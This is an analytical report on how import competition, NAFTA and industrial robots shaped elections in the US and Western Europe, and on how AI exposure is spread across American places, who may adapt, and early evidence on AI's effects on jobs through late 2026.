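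Presidential elections make places easier to compare because everyone chooses between the same candidates. The more exposed county shifted about 0.9 points towards the Republican between 2000 and 2008, and 1.0 point between 2000 and 2016. Autor and colleagues calculated in a related note that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the 2016 election, if the China shock had been half as large. They describe the exercise as restrictive because it assumes that imports affected the result only through each county's vote share.

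### More seats without more votes

Republicans won more seats in exposed districts although their share of the House vote there hardly changed, or even fell. For example, across three hypothetical districts, the Republican share could fall from 70% to 66% in a safe Republican seat and from 30% to 29% in a safe Democratic seat, but rise from 49% to 52% in a close one. Republicans would then gain the close seat even though their average share fell.

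Autor and colleagues find that Republican losses in safe districts, mainly safe Republican ones, slightly outweigh Republican gains in competitive districts. They call a district safe if the same party won at least 55% of the two-party vote in every election from 2002 to 2010, which gives 129 safe Democratic districts, 124 safe Republican ones and 179 competitive ones. More exposed districts also had more Republican wins by margins of up to 20 points and fewer landslides.

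All three estimates are imprecise. The sorting also uses the results of the elections under study. A seat that changed hands cannot count as safe, so every seat Republicans captured falls into the competitive group by definition. Some of the Republican gain in that group therefore comes from how the seats were sorted.

The puzzle may also be smaller than it looks. The estimate is −0.5 points with a range from −6 to 5, so the Republican vote share could have risen by several points in exposed districts rather than staying the same.

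Che and co-authors, in a 2016 working paper on trade liberalisation with China and American elections, found that Democrats gained House votes in the more exposed counties. Autor and colleagues regard their own vote-share result as broadly in line with that one. On House elections, then, the two studies differ mostly in what they count. (County totals are also hard to interpret when a county is split among gerrymandered districts.)

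The two studies do conflict on presidential elections, where Che and co-authors found that trade exposure hurt Republican candidates. Autor and colleagues reply that this estimate pools every election from 1992 to 2008, including those in which a sitting president was running, and comes from a single regression with many overlapping controls. Those are fair reasons to give the estimate less weight, but they do not show that it is wrong. The different years studied do not resolve the conflict, because Autor and colleagues find a Republican gain by 2008, the last election in the pooled estimate.

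### White-majority and minority-majority areas

The same shock had opposite political effects depending on an area's racial and ethnic makeup. In counties where most voting-age adults were non-Hispanic white, conservative Republicans gained from 2010 onwards. In the other counties, the more exposed areas became 21.5 percentage points more likely to elect a liberal Democrat by 2016 and 21.1 points less likely to elect a moderate one.

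This asymmetry explains much of the net Republican gain, because the party balance in Congress changes when a conservative Republican replaces a moderate Democrat but not when a liberal Democrat does. White-majority areas also made up 370 of the 432 districts.

National surveys from the Pew Research Center show a similar divergence, without linking it to trade. From 2004 to 2015, the share of non-Hispanic white respondents with conservative views rose from 22% to 35%, while the share of all other respondents with liberal views rose from 37% to 44%. Autor and colleagues warn that each further split of the data raises the risk of a false positive. Splitting the data by county also cannot show how white and minority residents of the same county voted.

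### Western Europe

*The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2017) applied a similar design to 76 elections in 15 countries between 1988 and 2007. Colantone and Stanig measured each region's exposure to Chinese imports by combining import growth in the two years before each election with the region's earlier mix of industries. They compared regions only within the same country and election, and used Chinese exports to the United States as an instrument for exposure.

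The region at the 75th percentile faced about €50 more import growth per worker than the region at the 25th. That difference raised the radical-right vote by about 0.7 percentage points, a modest but real addition to an average share of 5%. Without the instrument, the estimate is only 0.2 points. It ranges from about 0.5 to 1 point when Colantone and Stanig allow trends to differ between regions according to their earlier mix of industries, skills or immigrants. Exposed regions also moved towards nationalist and right-wing parties more generally.

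In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, voters chose between Leave and Remain rather than between parties. In *Globalisation and Brexit*, Colantone and Stanig find that a one-standard-deviation increase in a region's exposure to Chinese imports raised the Leave vote by 2 percentage points across 167 regions. In Wales, they compare the region of Cardiff and the Vale of Glamorgan, which had little exposure, with the Gwent Valleys, which had a lot. Imports account for about 4.5 points of the 16-point gap in the Leave vote, so most of the gap has other causes even though the two regions were chosen for their contrast.

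Many Leave voters gave immigration as their reason, but regions with more immigrants were generally no more likely to vote Leave. The published article, *Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018), reports an exception where more immigrants had come from countries that had recently joined the EU. The Leave vote was higher in those regions. People in regions hit harder by imports also held more negative views of immigration, whatever its local level. This suggests that hostility to immigration was partly a response to economic decline, though immigration itself also played some part.

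Germany is a useful check because China and Eastern Europe sold it goods that displaced German workers but also bought German machinery and cars. Dippel, Gold and Heblich (2015), in *Globalization and Its (Dis-)Content*, studied every party from 1987 to 2009 and found that only the extreme right's vote share responded significantly to trade, rising where imports grew. *The Effect of Trade on Workers and Voters*, by Dippel, Gold and colleagues, confirms that exports had the opposite effect. If voters simply disliked foreign trade, regions with many exporters should have moved right too.

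The German effects are small. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The Economic Mechanism Behind the Populist Backlash to Globalization*, a rise of one standard deviation in net imports (€1,346 per worker) cuts a county's employment by about 3.2%, which adds 0.13 points to the far-right vote. Including changes in wages, unemployment and the mix of industries raises the figure to 0.21 points. The total effect of trade is smaller than this, so trade must also have reduced the far-right vote in some way outside the labour market, perhaps through cheaper goods. VoxEU's *Globalisation and anti-globalisation voters* instead attributes about two-thirds of the total effect to the labour market. The labour market is the main channel in both accounts, but they differ on whether other channels added to the effect or offset it.

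### NAFTA and the party that promoted it

Voters could not easily tell which party to hold responsible for the China shock. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994 was easier to attribute to a party because President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, had publicly championed it. *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2024) compared counties by the share of their 1990 employment in industries vulnerable to the agreement. In a 2020 draft, Choi and colleagues estimated that by 2000 employment in the most exposed quarter of counties had fallen roughly 5% to 8% relative to the least exposed quarter. People did not leave these counties in large numbers, and federal aid for displaced workers covered only a tiny share of the losses.

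The exposed counties had historically voted Democratic, but by 2000 they were voting mostly Republican in House elections. The shift was larger among white voters, especially men and people without a college degree, and among social conservatives.

In surveys that questioned the same people from 1992 to 1994, respondents with protectionist views moved towards the Republicans while the country was debating NAFTA and starting to implement it. The wider study finds that protectionist voters left Clinton's party wherever they lived. The job losses began only in the mid-1990s, so some voters were reacting to the policy itself, or to what they feared it would do, rather than to factory closures. This was easy because voters could see who was responsible for the agreement, but it's less obvious whom they would punish for a technology that thousands of employers adopt separately.

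### Robots

Job losses from robots can show how much of the political reaction depended on having a foreign competitor to blame. If anger at China or at trade deals explained all of it, places that lost work to robots should have voted much as before.

*Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) finds that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in American labour markets that had adopted more industrial robots, even after accounting for exposure to imports and offshoring. It estimates that Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if exposure to robots had not risen in the years just before the election. A smaller China shock would also have given her those three states. Both claims can be true, because in states that close any influence worth about a point can be called decisive. For the same reason, neither result should be treated as the only explanation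 of 2016.

Comparing places may miss part of the effect of automation, because a robot can displace one worker and raise another's pay in the same town. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) therefore compared individuals in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which occupations each person would probably have held before automation spread, then measured exposure to robots by combining how easily machines could do those jobs with how fast the person's country was installing robots. Current jobs could mislead, because someone whom a robot displaced from a car plant may now stack shelves and so appear safe from robots.

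People with higher exposure on this measure were more likely to support the radical right. The result held after the researchers controlled for nativism, cultural traditionalism, fears about social status and globalisation. Displacement can therefore change votes even where regional data show little of it, because the workers who lose out live in the same places as those who gain.

Autor and colleagues suggest that trade had such strong political effects because its damage was so concentrated in particular places and groups, whereas earlier technological change affected wealthy cities full of professionals as well as factory towns. This is a conjecture, since their study does not compare a concentrated shock with an equally large dispersed one. It is directly relevant to AI, but the robot studies are somewhat at odds with it. Concentration probably strengthens a political reaction but does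 not seem to be necessary for one.

### Why voters moved, and why mostly to the right

Workers who lost jobs to imports or robots mostly did not respond by voting for the left, even though they might be expected to want more generous unemployment benefits. Researchers have proposed several overlapping reasons for this.

Voters may punish whoever is in office, but this explains only some of the results. It best fits NAFTA and the Republican surge of 2010, when Democrats held both the White House and Congress. Autor and colleagues also cite two earlier American studies in which voters punished incumbents for import competition. But exposed counties moved towards the Republican presidential candidate between 2000 and 2008, even though the outgoing president was a Republican. Autor and colleagues also report that a study by Feigenbaum and Hall found that sitting members of Congress from exposed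 districts were no more likely to lose in the years up to 2008. Nor does punishing incumbents explain why voters in minority-majority areas would replace a moderate Democrat with a liberal one.

Competition for public money could explain why white and minority voters respond differently to the same shock. Import competition raises the number of people claiming benefits and reduces local tax revenue, leaving less public money to share. If white voters expect conservative Republicans to favour them, and minority voters expect the same of liberal Democrats, the two groups will move toward opposite parties. This matches the split between counties, but it doesn't explain why exposed places also became more protectionist, since tariffs have little effect on who gets the existing budget.

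Theories of group identity explain both facts. In a model by Gennaioli and Tabellini, people can see politics as a conflict between classes or between nationalists and cosmopolitans. When globalisation makes the second conflict more prominent, people who lose from globalisation identify more with the nation and less with their class. They then demand more protection and less redistribution, even though redistribution might help them. The British finding fits this model well, because imports changed people's attitudes to immigration.

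Evidence is mixed on which voters responded to import competition. Colantone and Stanig surveyed responses from about 60,000 Europeans and found that imports raised support for the radical right about as much among service and public-sector workers, whose own jobs were not threatened by Chinese factories, as among others. The British survey gave a similar result. This suggests that people respond to their region's fortunes as well as their own. In Germany, however, Dippel and colleagues found that low-skilled manufacturing workers responded most. Their survey is better suited to detecting individual changes because it follows the same people over time, but it covers only one country. A response that spreads beyond displaced workers would matter a great deal, because those workers alone are rarely numerous enough to swing a district.

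Politicians may also exploit a shock. A model by Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shapiro shows how a candidate can gain by taking extreme positions on divisive issues, if these bring out core supporters and their money faster than they put off everyone else. This model would predict higher turnout, larger donations from both ends of the spectrum and narrow Republican wins. Autor and colleagues suspect that identity and opportunism reinforce each other, but say they cannot definitively separate competition for resources from identity. Their evidence for divisive campaigning is also indirect, because it comes from vote margins and donations rather than from what candidates said.

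Germany provides better evidence that the parties available to voters affect how they respond to trade shocks. BST Europe found that after the right-populist Alternative for Germany (AfD) appeared in 2013, it gained votes in districts with more import competition at the next two elections, while the Social Democrats lost votes there. The effect that earlier research had found on older far-right parties was no longer visible. The grievance predated the AfD, but it now benefited the AfD, a more successful party, instead of the older ones.

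Colantone and Stanig put more emphasis on governments' failures. In their account, Western European voters accepted open trade after the Second World War in return for a welfare state that would protect them from its risks. As capital became more mobile and harder to tax, governments' promises of compensation became less believable. Parties that combined tariffs and nationalism with lower taxes could then appeal to both displaced workers and parts of the middle class.

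This is a plausible explanation for why the left did not benefit, but their regional estimates do not test it because they do not compare more and less generous governments. The evidence they cite that comes closest to a test is Swank and Betz's study of 83 European elections in the 1980s and 1990s. It found that openness to trade was associated with more support for the radical right, but less strongly in countries with universal welfare states. Those countries differ in many other ways, so this is only a correlation.

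## Where AI exposure is concentrated

In the United States, AI exposure is highest in well-educated metropolitan areas such as San Jose, Seattle and Washington, most of which vote Democratic. Places that rely on manufacturing, hospitals and shops rank low. Exposure varies much less from place to place than import competition did, although job losses could vary more than exposure does.

### From tasks to places

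Most exposure scores start from O\*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations as lists of tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked human raters and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to score these tasks. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It scores 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplementary ones.

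Suppose a clerk has two core tasks, writing letters and checking invoices, each weighted 0.4, and one supplementary task, greeting visitors, weighted 0.2. If a chatbot alone can halve the time for letters, halving the time for invoices requires extra software, and neither helps with visitors, the tasks score 1, 0.5 and 0. The clerk's overall score is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.6.

A place's exposure is the average of these scores across its workers:

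*Eₚ = Σₒ (Lₚₒ ÷ Lₚ) × eₒ*

- Eₚ is the AI exposure of place p.
- Lₚₒ is the number of people in place p who work in occupation o.
- Lₚ is the total number of workers in place p.
- eₒ is the score of occupation o, which is the same everywhere.
- Σₒ means that the results for all occupations are added up.

This formula, like the one for Chinese imports, combines national figures with the local mix of jobs. But eₒ is a judgement about what AI could do, while the import formula was based on goods that had already arrived.

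Exposure estimates depend heavily on how much weight is given to tasks that need software beyond a chatbot. The human raters' average score for an occupation is 0.30 when these tasks get half weight, 0.14 when they get no weight and 0.46 when they get full weight. The share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed is about 19% with half weight, 3% with no weight and up to 49% with full weight. Companies have built much of this software since 2023, so the higher figures are probably the better guide now.

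Individual exposure scores are rough. Human raters and GPT-4 gave a task the same rating only 66% of the time. The human raters knew language models well but mostly did not work in the occupations they were judging. Barbers, for example, received a fairly high exposure score. Eloundou and colleagues also concede that the scores would be largely invalid if jobs cannot be broken into separate tasks.

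*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) argues that scoring tasks one at a time understates the risk of displacement. AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps on their own, can also do some of the coordination that might seem to keep a paralegal's job safe, such as deciding which clause to research first and fitting the pieces together. In the paper's example, agents close a company's monthly books at 80% of a bookkeeper's quality, and one person checks the work of fifty agents. The employer then has little reason to keep bookkeepers for the remaining 20%.

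### What AI could do and what people use it for

Law, old software or the need for human checking can delay the use of AI for years. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising prescription refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do this when it published a study of AI's labour-market effects in March 2026. The study introduces observed exposure, a measure that counts a task only if AI could speed it up and enough people already use Claude for it at work. Automated uses count double, as in the county scores from Muro and colleagues, and each task is weighted by the time workers spend on it.

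AI could speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude's observed coverage of those tasks was 33%. Among individual occupations, computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, and data-entry workers had 67%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, had no observed coverage.

EIG chose a measure of what AI could do because it is more useful for looking ahead. Observed use is better evidence of where employers have begun to change how work is done, and it agrees slightly better with official forecasts. Anthropic found that for each 10-point increase in an occupation's observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of its employment growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. It found no such relationship for the theoretical scores alone. This is weak support for the observed measure, because the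 bureau's figures are also predictions.

Observed exposure also depends on who Anthropic's customers are. The March Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on the company's chat service. Maps based on Claude usage data therefore probably overstate the exposure of software centres relative to cities whose office workers use other models.

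### How much places differ

In June 2026, EIG compared exposure to AI with exposure to Chinese imports across commuting zones. The ten zones most exposed to imports averaged 5.8 times the average zone's exposure, the next 40 averaged 3.2 times, and the 50 after that averaged 2.1 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI averaged only about 1.2 times the average zone's exposure to AI.

Competition from Chinese imports was uneven across the country because most industries faced none. By EIG's count, 82% of American workers were in industries where Chinese imports did not rise as a share of output between 1991 and 2007. About 5%, or 6 million people, were in industries where the share rose by at least 15 percentage points. Toy and shoe factories were in relatively few towns, but nearly every town has people whose work is exposed to AI, such as keeping accounts, answering customers and writing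 reports.

A region with 1.2 times the AI exposure of another will not necessarily have 1.2 times the job losses. Suppose two towns are the same size, and in each, office jobs have an exposure score of 0.6 and all other jobs score 0.2.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs in offices | 30% | 45% |
| Exposure from office jobs | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Exposure from other jobs | 0.14 | 0.11 |
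| Total exposure | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Jobs lost if 10% of office workers lose theirs | 3% | 4.5% |

Town B's average exposure is about 1.2 times Town A's, but its job losses are 1.5 times as large. The averages include the low scores of cooks and mechanics, who all keep their jobs in this example. Those scores add a similar amount to both towns' averages, so average exposure understates the difference in job losses.

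The gap in job losses between cities would grow if the losses fell on fewer occupations. If AI eliminated only programming jobs, a city where 6% of workers are programmers would lose six times as large a share of its jobs as a city where 1% are. The two cities could still have similar average exposure to AI, since both employ many clerks and managers. AI exposure is spread far more evenly across regions than import exposure was, as EIG says, but the concentration of job losses would depend on which exposed jobs disappear.

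Other measures show a similar pattern. In August 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, ranked 386 metropolitan areas by the skills listed in their job postings. Each area's score is the percentage of skills in a typical local posting that generative AI could largely or fully take over. San Jose scored highest (59), followed by Seattle (57), Washington (54), San Francisco (53) and Austin (52). The average was 44, and the lowest scores, in Homosassa Springs in Florida and Gettysburg in Pennsylvania, were about 40. The top ten also includes two less obvious places, Lexington Park in Maryland and Huntsville in Alabama, where many postings are for defence and aerospace engineers.

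*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, by Digital Planet, a research group at Tufts University, forecasts job losses over two to five years. Its middle scenario puts 9.3 million of 151 million jobs at risk, or about 6%, with a range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million. San Jose, Washington and Durham in North Carolina are near the top of its ranking of places, along with university towns such as Boulder and Ann Arbor. The ranking is more trustworthy than the job totals, because the forecast leaves out any jobs that AI creates and assumes that each extra percentage point of automation removes 0.75 points of employment.

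| Measure | Most exposed places | Average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese import exposure (EIG) | Ten commuting zones | All zones | 5.8 |
| AI exposure (EIG) | Ten commuting zones | All zones | 1.2 |
| Skills in job advertisements (Indeed Hiring Lab) | Ten metropolitan areas, about 52 | 44 | 1.2 |
| Forecast share of jobs lost (Digital Planet) | District of Columbia, 11.3% | 6.2% | 1.8 |

The last ratio is not strictly comparable with the others because it uses one small, unusual place instead of an average of ten. Still, as the two-town example suggests, it is higher because Digital Planet expects very different losses across industries, about 18% in information and under 1% in hotels and restaurants, which makes a place's mix of jobs matter more.

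### How exposed places vote

Muro and colleagues matched their county exposure scores, which use Claude's records, with the 2024 presidential election results. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic, a large share given that most American counties vote Republican. These 62 counties hold 75% of the 100 counties' population and include Manhattan, San Francisco, and the counties around San Jose, Seattle and Minneapolis. In the 100 counties, between 14% and 19% of workers are in occupations where AI can do the tasks and people already use it more to automate the work than to assist with it.

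Muro and colleagues attribute the pattern to where different occupations cluster. Graduates with office jobs tend to live in cities, and many voted Democratic long before AI chatbots were widely known. One study they cite, however, suggests that AI adoption has helped Democrats by creating jobs and attracting educated workers.

States follow the same pattern. Exposure runs from 13% to 17% in Massachusetts, New York, California and the Washington area, compared with 10% to 11% in Mississippi, Wyoming, North Dakota and Nevada. Presidential swing states are spread across the range. Arizona and Georgia are among the 15 most exposed states, and Nevada is last. Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin are in the middle.

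AI would therefore affect different voters than import competition did. Job losses in Manhattan or San Francisco would have to be enormous to change which party wins there. They could more easily change which Democrats win primaries, much as exposure to trade was associated with more liberal Democrats in areas where most voters belonged to minorities. Losses in Phoenix or Atlanta could matter more in a presidential election, even if they were smaller.

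### Differences in timing

Two regions with the same exposure may not lose jobs at the same time. Suppose each loses 5% of its jobs at a steady rate over four years, but one starts two years earlier. At an election two years after the first losses, one region has lost 2.5% of its jobs and the other none. Voters would see a regional crisis, even though a map of exposure would show no difference between the two regions.

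Gupta and Kumar model such lags for five technology regions. They assume that the use of AI agents follows an S-shaped curve:

*adoption in year t = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))*

Here L is the highest level adoption will reach, k is how fast it rises, and t₀ is the year it reaches half of L. They set t₀ at early 2024 for the San Francisco Bay Area, the start of 2025 for Seattle, Austin and Boston, and late 2025 for New York. They give the later regions slower growth and lower ceilings. With their values, adoption in mid-2026 comes to about 80% in the Bay Area, 61% in Seattle and 46% in New York.

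Gupta and Kumar expect Seattle's experience in 2026 and 2027 to preview what non-technical workers nationally will face between 2028 and 2030, a lag of two to three years. This forecast is better read as a scenario than as a finding. They chose the curves' values with the help of patent counts, venture capital and business surveys, so the lags between regions are assumptions of the model. The national forecast also extends the pattern beyond the five regions. The occupations they scored were in finance, law, health care, sales and administration, but not in computing, where Claude's observed coverage is highest.

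The gaps between states in actual Claude use are closing, though more slowly than before. The five states with the most use per person accounted for 30% of the total (adjusted for population) in August 2025 and 24% in February 2026. Anthropic estimates that at that rate, states would reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from its previous estimate of two to five. Even if use were equal, displacement might not be, because a state with more programmers would still have more programming jobs to lose.

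### Whether exposed workers would adapt

EIG argues that AI exposure is concentrated among the kinds of workers who coped best with earlier shocks. Among workers with at least half their tasks exposed to AI, 18% have an advanced degree and 17% have no more than a high-school diploma. Most of the workers who were highly exposed to Chinese imports had no more than a high-school diploma, and only 6% had an advanced degree. American workers overall became better educated between the two periods, which skews the comparison a little, but the gap remains when EIG compares each group with other workers of its time.

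The AI group is also better paid. About 43% are in the top third of earners, as are nearly two-thirds of those with at least 90% of their tasks exposed. EIG cites evidence that Chinese competition had essentially no effect on the earnings of the best-paid third of manufacturing workers over 16 years. It also cites Danny Yagan's finding that, after the 2007–2009 recession, workers who had earned the most were the least likely to be jobless in 2015. EIG suggests that educated workers are more willing to move and have skills that more employers want. Places with many graduates also tend to attract new residents and have more people who can start businesses.

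Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tested part of this argument by building an index of workers' capacity to adapt. For each of 356 occupations, it combines four things in equal parts:

- typical savings, after debts and leaving out homes, businesses and cars
- how closely the job's skills match those of other occupations, especially growing ones
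- how densely employed the areas are where its workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

The index of workers' capacity to adapt to job displacement rises with AI exposure, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Marketing managers and web designers score near the top of the index. But 6.1 million highly exposed workers are in the bottom quarter for capacity, and most of them are office clerks and secretaries. About 86% of these 6.1 million workers are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

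These clerical workers are spread quite evenly, which fits Autor's remark that America has no clerical capital. They make up 3.9% of workers in the average metropolitan or smaller urban area, and between 3.1% and 5.2% in 90% of them. The highest shares, up to 6.9%, are in college towns such as Laramie in Wyoming and state capitals such as Springfield in Illinois, where universities and state agencies employ many administrators. In San Jose, the most exposed metropolitan area on Indeed's ranking, the share is only 2.9%. Exposure is therefore a poor guide to where displaced workers would struggle most.

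Education may protect workers less than EIG suggests. Manning and Aguirre cite an American study by Braga in which job loss cut wages by 20% for graduates and 3% for people who had not finished high school, perhaps because graduates had more skills that were valuable only to their old employer. But a Swedish study by Athey and co-authors found smaller losses among the better educated. Graduates' savings may still get them through a long job search, but they cannot count on finding a job that pays as well.

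EIG concedes that AI could also displace workers faster than imports did, since replacing someone who works on a laptop could be as simple as installing an AI agent. The shock could also be broader, as about 27% of workers have at least half their tasks exposed to AI, compared with the 5% who were highly exposed to Chinese imports.

EIG doubts that AI will displace most of these workers quickly, because the computing hardware would take years to build and is already becoming more expensive. It adds that central banks could do more about a national slump than a regional one, and that rapid economic growth would create demand for other workers. The hardware limit is a good reason to doubt a sudden collapse, but a weaker reason to doubt steady losses over a decade. If a fifth of the broadly exposed group lost their jobs, that would be more than 5% of all American workers. EIG classes about as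 many workers as highly exposed to Chinese imports, and many of them kept their jobs.

A more serious problem for the optimistic case is that two of its arguments conflict. EIG expects AI's effects to be spread across the country and expects educated workers to adapt partly by moving. But moving helps most when jobs are scarce in one place and plentiful in another. If employers in Boston, Chicago and Denver all need fewer financial analysts, a displaced analyst gains little by moving from one of those cities to another.

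The same problem affects skills that seem transferable. A financial analyst's skills closely match those of accountants and management consultants, which raises the analyst's score on Manning and Aguirre's index. The index adjusts for official forecasts of growth in those occupations, but it does not lower the score to reflect that AI can do much of their work too. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from local job losses, where related occupations remained stable. They write that if AI affects many related jobs at once, the number of available jobs may matter more than a worker's own characteristics.

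Exposed professionals will probably adapt well if displacement is gradual and leaves most related occupations intact. There is much less reason for optimism from earlier shocks if displacement is broad, because those shocks rarely reduced demand for graduates' skills in every city at once.

AI also affects employers differently than the China shock did. Autor, in remarks that MIT republished, describes that shock as purely bad for American firms, which suddenly faced much cheaper rivals. AI can make firms more productive, so it appeals to them but may disrupt workers more. A town could therefore keep its main employer, and some of the tax revenue, even as that employer cut staff. Local decline might then be milder than it was after factory closures. Local businesses would also have a reason to defend AI even if their former employees opposed it.

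### Places with little exposure

Low exposure may be a disadvantage if AI mostly raises productivity, because the most exposed cities would gain and rural areas would fall behind even without losing jobs to AI. Orrell (2025), in *AI and American Dynamism*, argues that workers in cities with heavy AI use will experiment with it and learn from one another, that entrepreneurs will prefer to start firms there, and that ambitious people from rural areas will move to join them.

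Anthropic's usage records offer some evidence that people get better at using AI with practice, which would let early users keep an advantage for a while. People who had used Claude for at least six months had a conversation success rate about 4 percentage points higher than newer users, after accounting for the task, the model and the country. But early users may have been more skilled to begin with, and those who found Claude useless had presumably stopped using it and were left out of the comparison.

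Jobs that involve building or applying AI are also concentrated. Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven* reports that 30 metropolitan areas account for two-thirds of the country's AI-related job postings. It cites research by Kalyani and co-authors suggesting that a new technology can take around 50 years to spread fully, and that the places that pioneered it keep many of the most skilled jobs for decades. These figures concern jobs, so they are consistent with the much faster spread of Claude among ordinary users. A rural accountant can subscribe to an AI model even if no AI company has an office nearby.

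Forecasts of which places AI would hurt have already reversed once. Orrell recounts that in 2019, Brookings researchers used trends in earlier automation to predict that AI would most affect routine work, and therefore rural areas. Then language models proved good at writing, analysis and code, and a later Brookings map showed the greatest exposure in big cities. Orrell notes that construction, farming and hands-on health care remain relatively resistant only until robotics catches up. If it does, many of the places that lost factory jobs to imports and industrial robots would become exposed again.

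## Whether AI has cost jobs in the exposed places

By late 2026, AI had probably reduced the hiring of young Americans in exposed occupations, but it had not caused a visible wave of layoffs. The evidence that it has hurt particular regions is weaker. Seattle has lost many technology jobs, for example, but employers may have cut them because they had hired too many people during the pandemic.

### Slow hiring and few layoffs

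American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that layoffs were unusually rare. Employers laid off about 1% of their staff in September, and new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. But hiring was also slow, so a job market that was good for people who already had jobs was poor for new graduates.

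Layoffs may stay low only while the economy is growing. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that automation displaces few workers in good times and many more in downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. Briggs estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers.

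White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). It describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which a former commerce secretary co-founded. The report estimates that there are 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict, mainly because employers hired fewer people rather than cutting existing staff.

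The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the trend used to calculate it. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than that trend after 2019 even without AI, there would be no shortfall. The fall of 700,000 is firmer evidence that something has changed, but not of what caused it.

The August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll data from ADP to follow millions of Americans through June 2026. It finds no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. An earlier version, with data to September 2025, put the gap at 16% (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers comes mostly from reduced hiring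 and is concentrated in occupations where AI mainly replaces tasks instead of assisting with them.

The 19% gap is a relative effect, like the estimates for import competition, so it doesn't measure the share of these young people who are out of work. Suppose 1,000 young people have exposed jobs and 1,000 have other jobs. Employers then fill 105 fewer exposed jobs, and 105 more young people take other jobs. The totals become 895 and 1,105, so exposed employment is 19% below the other group's even though nobody is unemployed.

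This may be why *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no matching rise in unemployment. The paper compares June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years, because recent graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. Their unemployment did not rise significantly in summer 2026, either on its own or relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result. However, a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed in these figures.

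### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they use different data. Fairlie and Wu use the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, the survey's sample is much smaller than ADP's, which limits what it can show about narrow age groups in particular occupations. But ADP's customers may not be typical employers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the decline among young workers is larger in ADP's sample than in national surveys.

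Studies also measure different outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) finds that since large language models appeared, the rates at which people find and switch jobs have fallen more among workers with high AI exposure and adoption than among others. A lower job-finding rate need not raise unemployment if fewer people are also losing jobs.

Employers can also change a job without cutting it. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to score the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 for AI exposure. Average exposure fell after mid-2023. About 52% of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the more exposed jobs, 39% came from changes to the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest came from both changes happening together. A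 study that gives each occupation a fixed score would miss the changes in tasks within jobs.

The results for unemployment and employment overall are mixed too. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs chart that links AI exposure to unemployment in industries such as finance and telecoms. The chart appears to come from an internal report that circulated on social media, so it deserves less weight until Goldman publishes the method.

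### Commuting zones before generative AI

In *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), International Monetary Fund economist Huang applies the shift-share design to AI in 722 commuting zones from 2010 to 2021. Huang estimates each zone's likely AI adoption by combining the national share of firms using AI in each industry with the zone's 2010 industry mix. The measure covers five technologies, including machine learning, voice recognition and self-driving warehouse vehicles.

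American firms may adopt AI because business is good, which would make AI look better for employment than it is. Huang therefore uses an instrument built from AI adoption by industry in the European Union and each zone's employment mix in 1990, before information technology had spread widely. The estimates also account for industrial robots and import competition.

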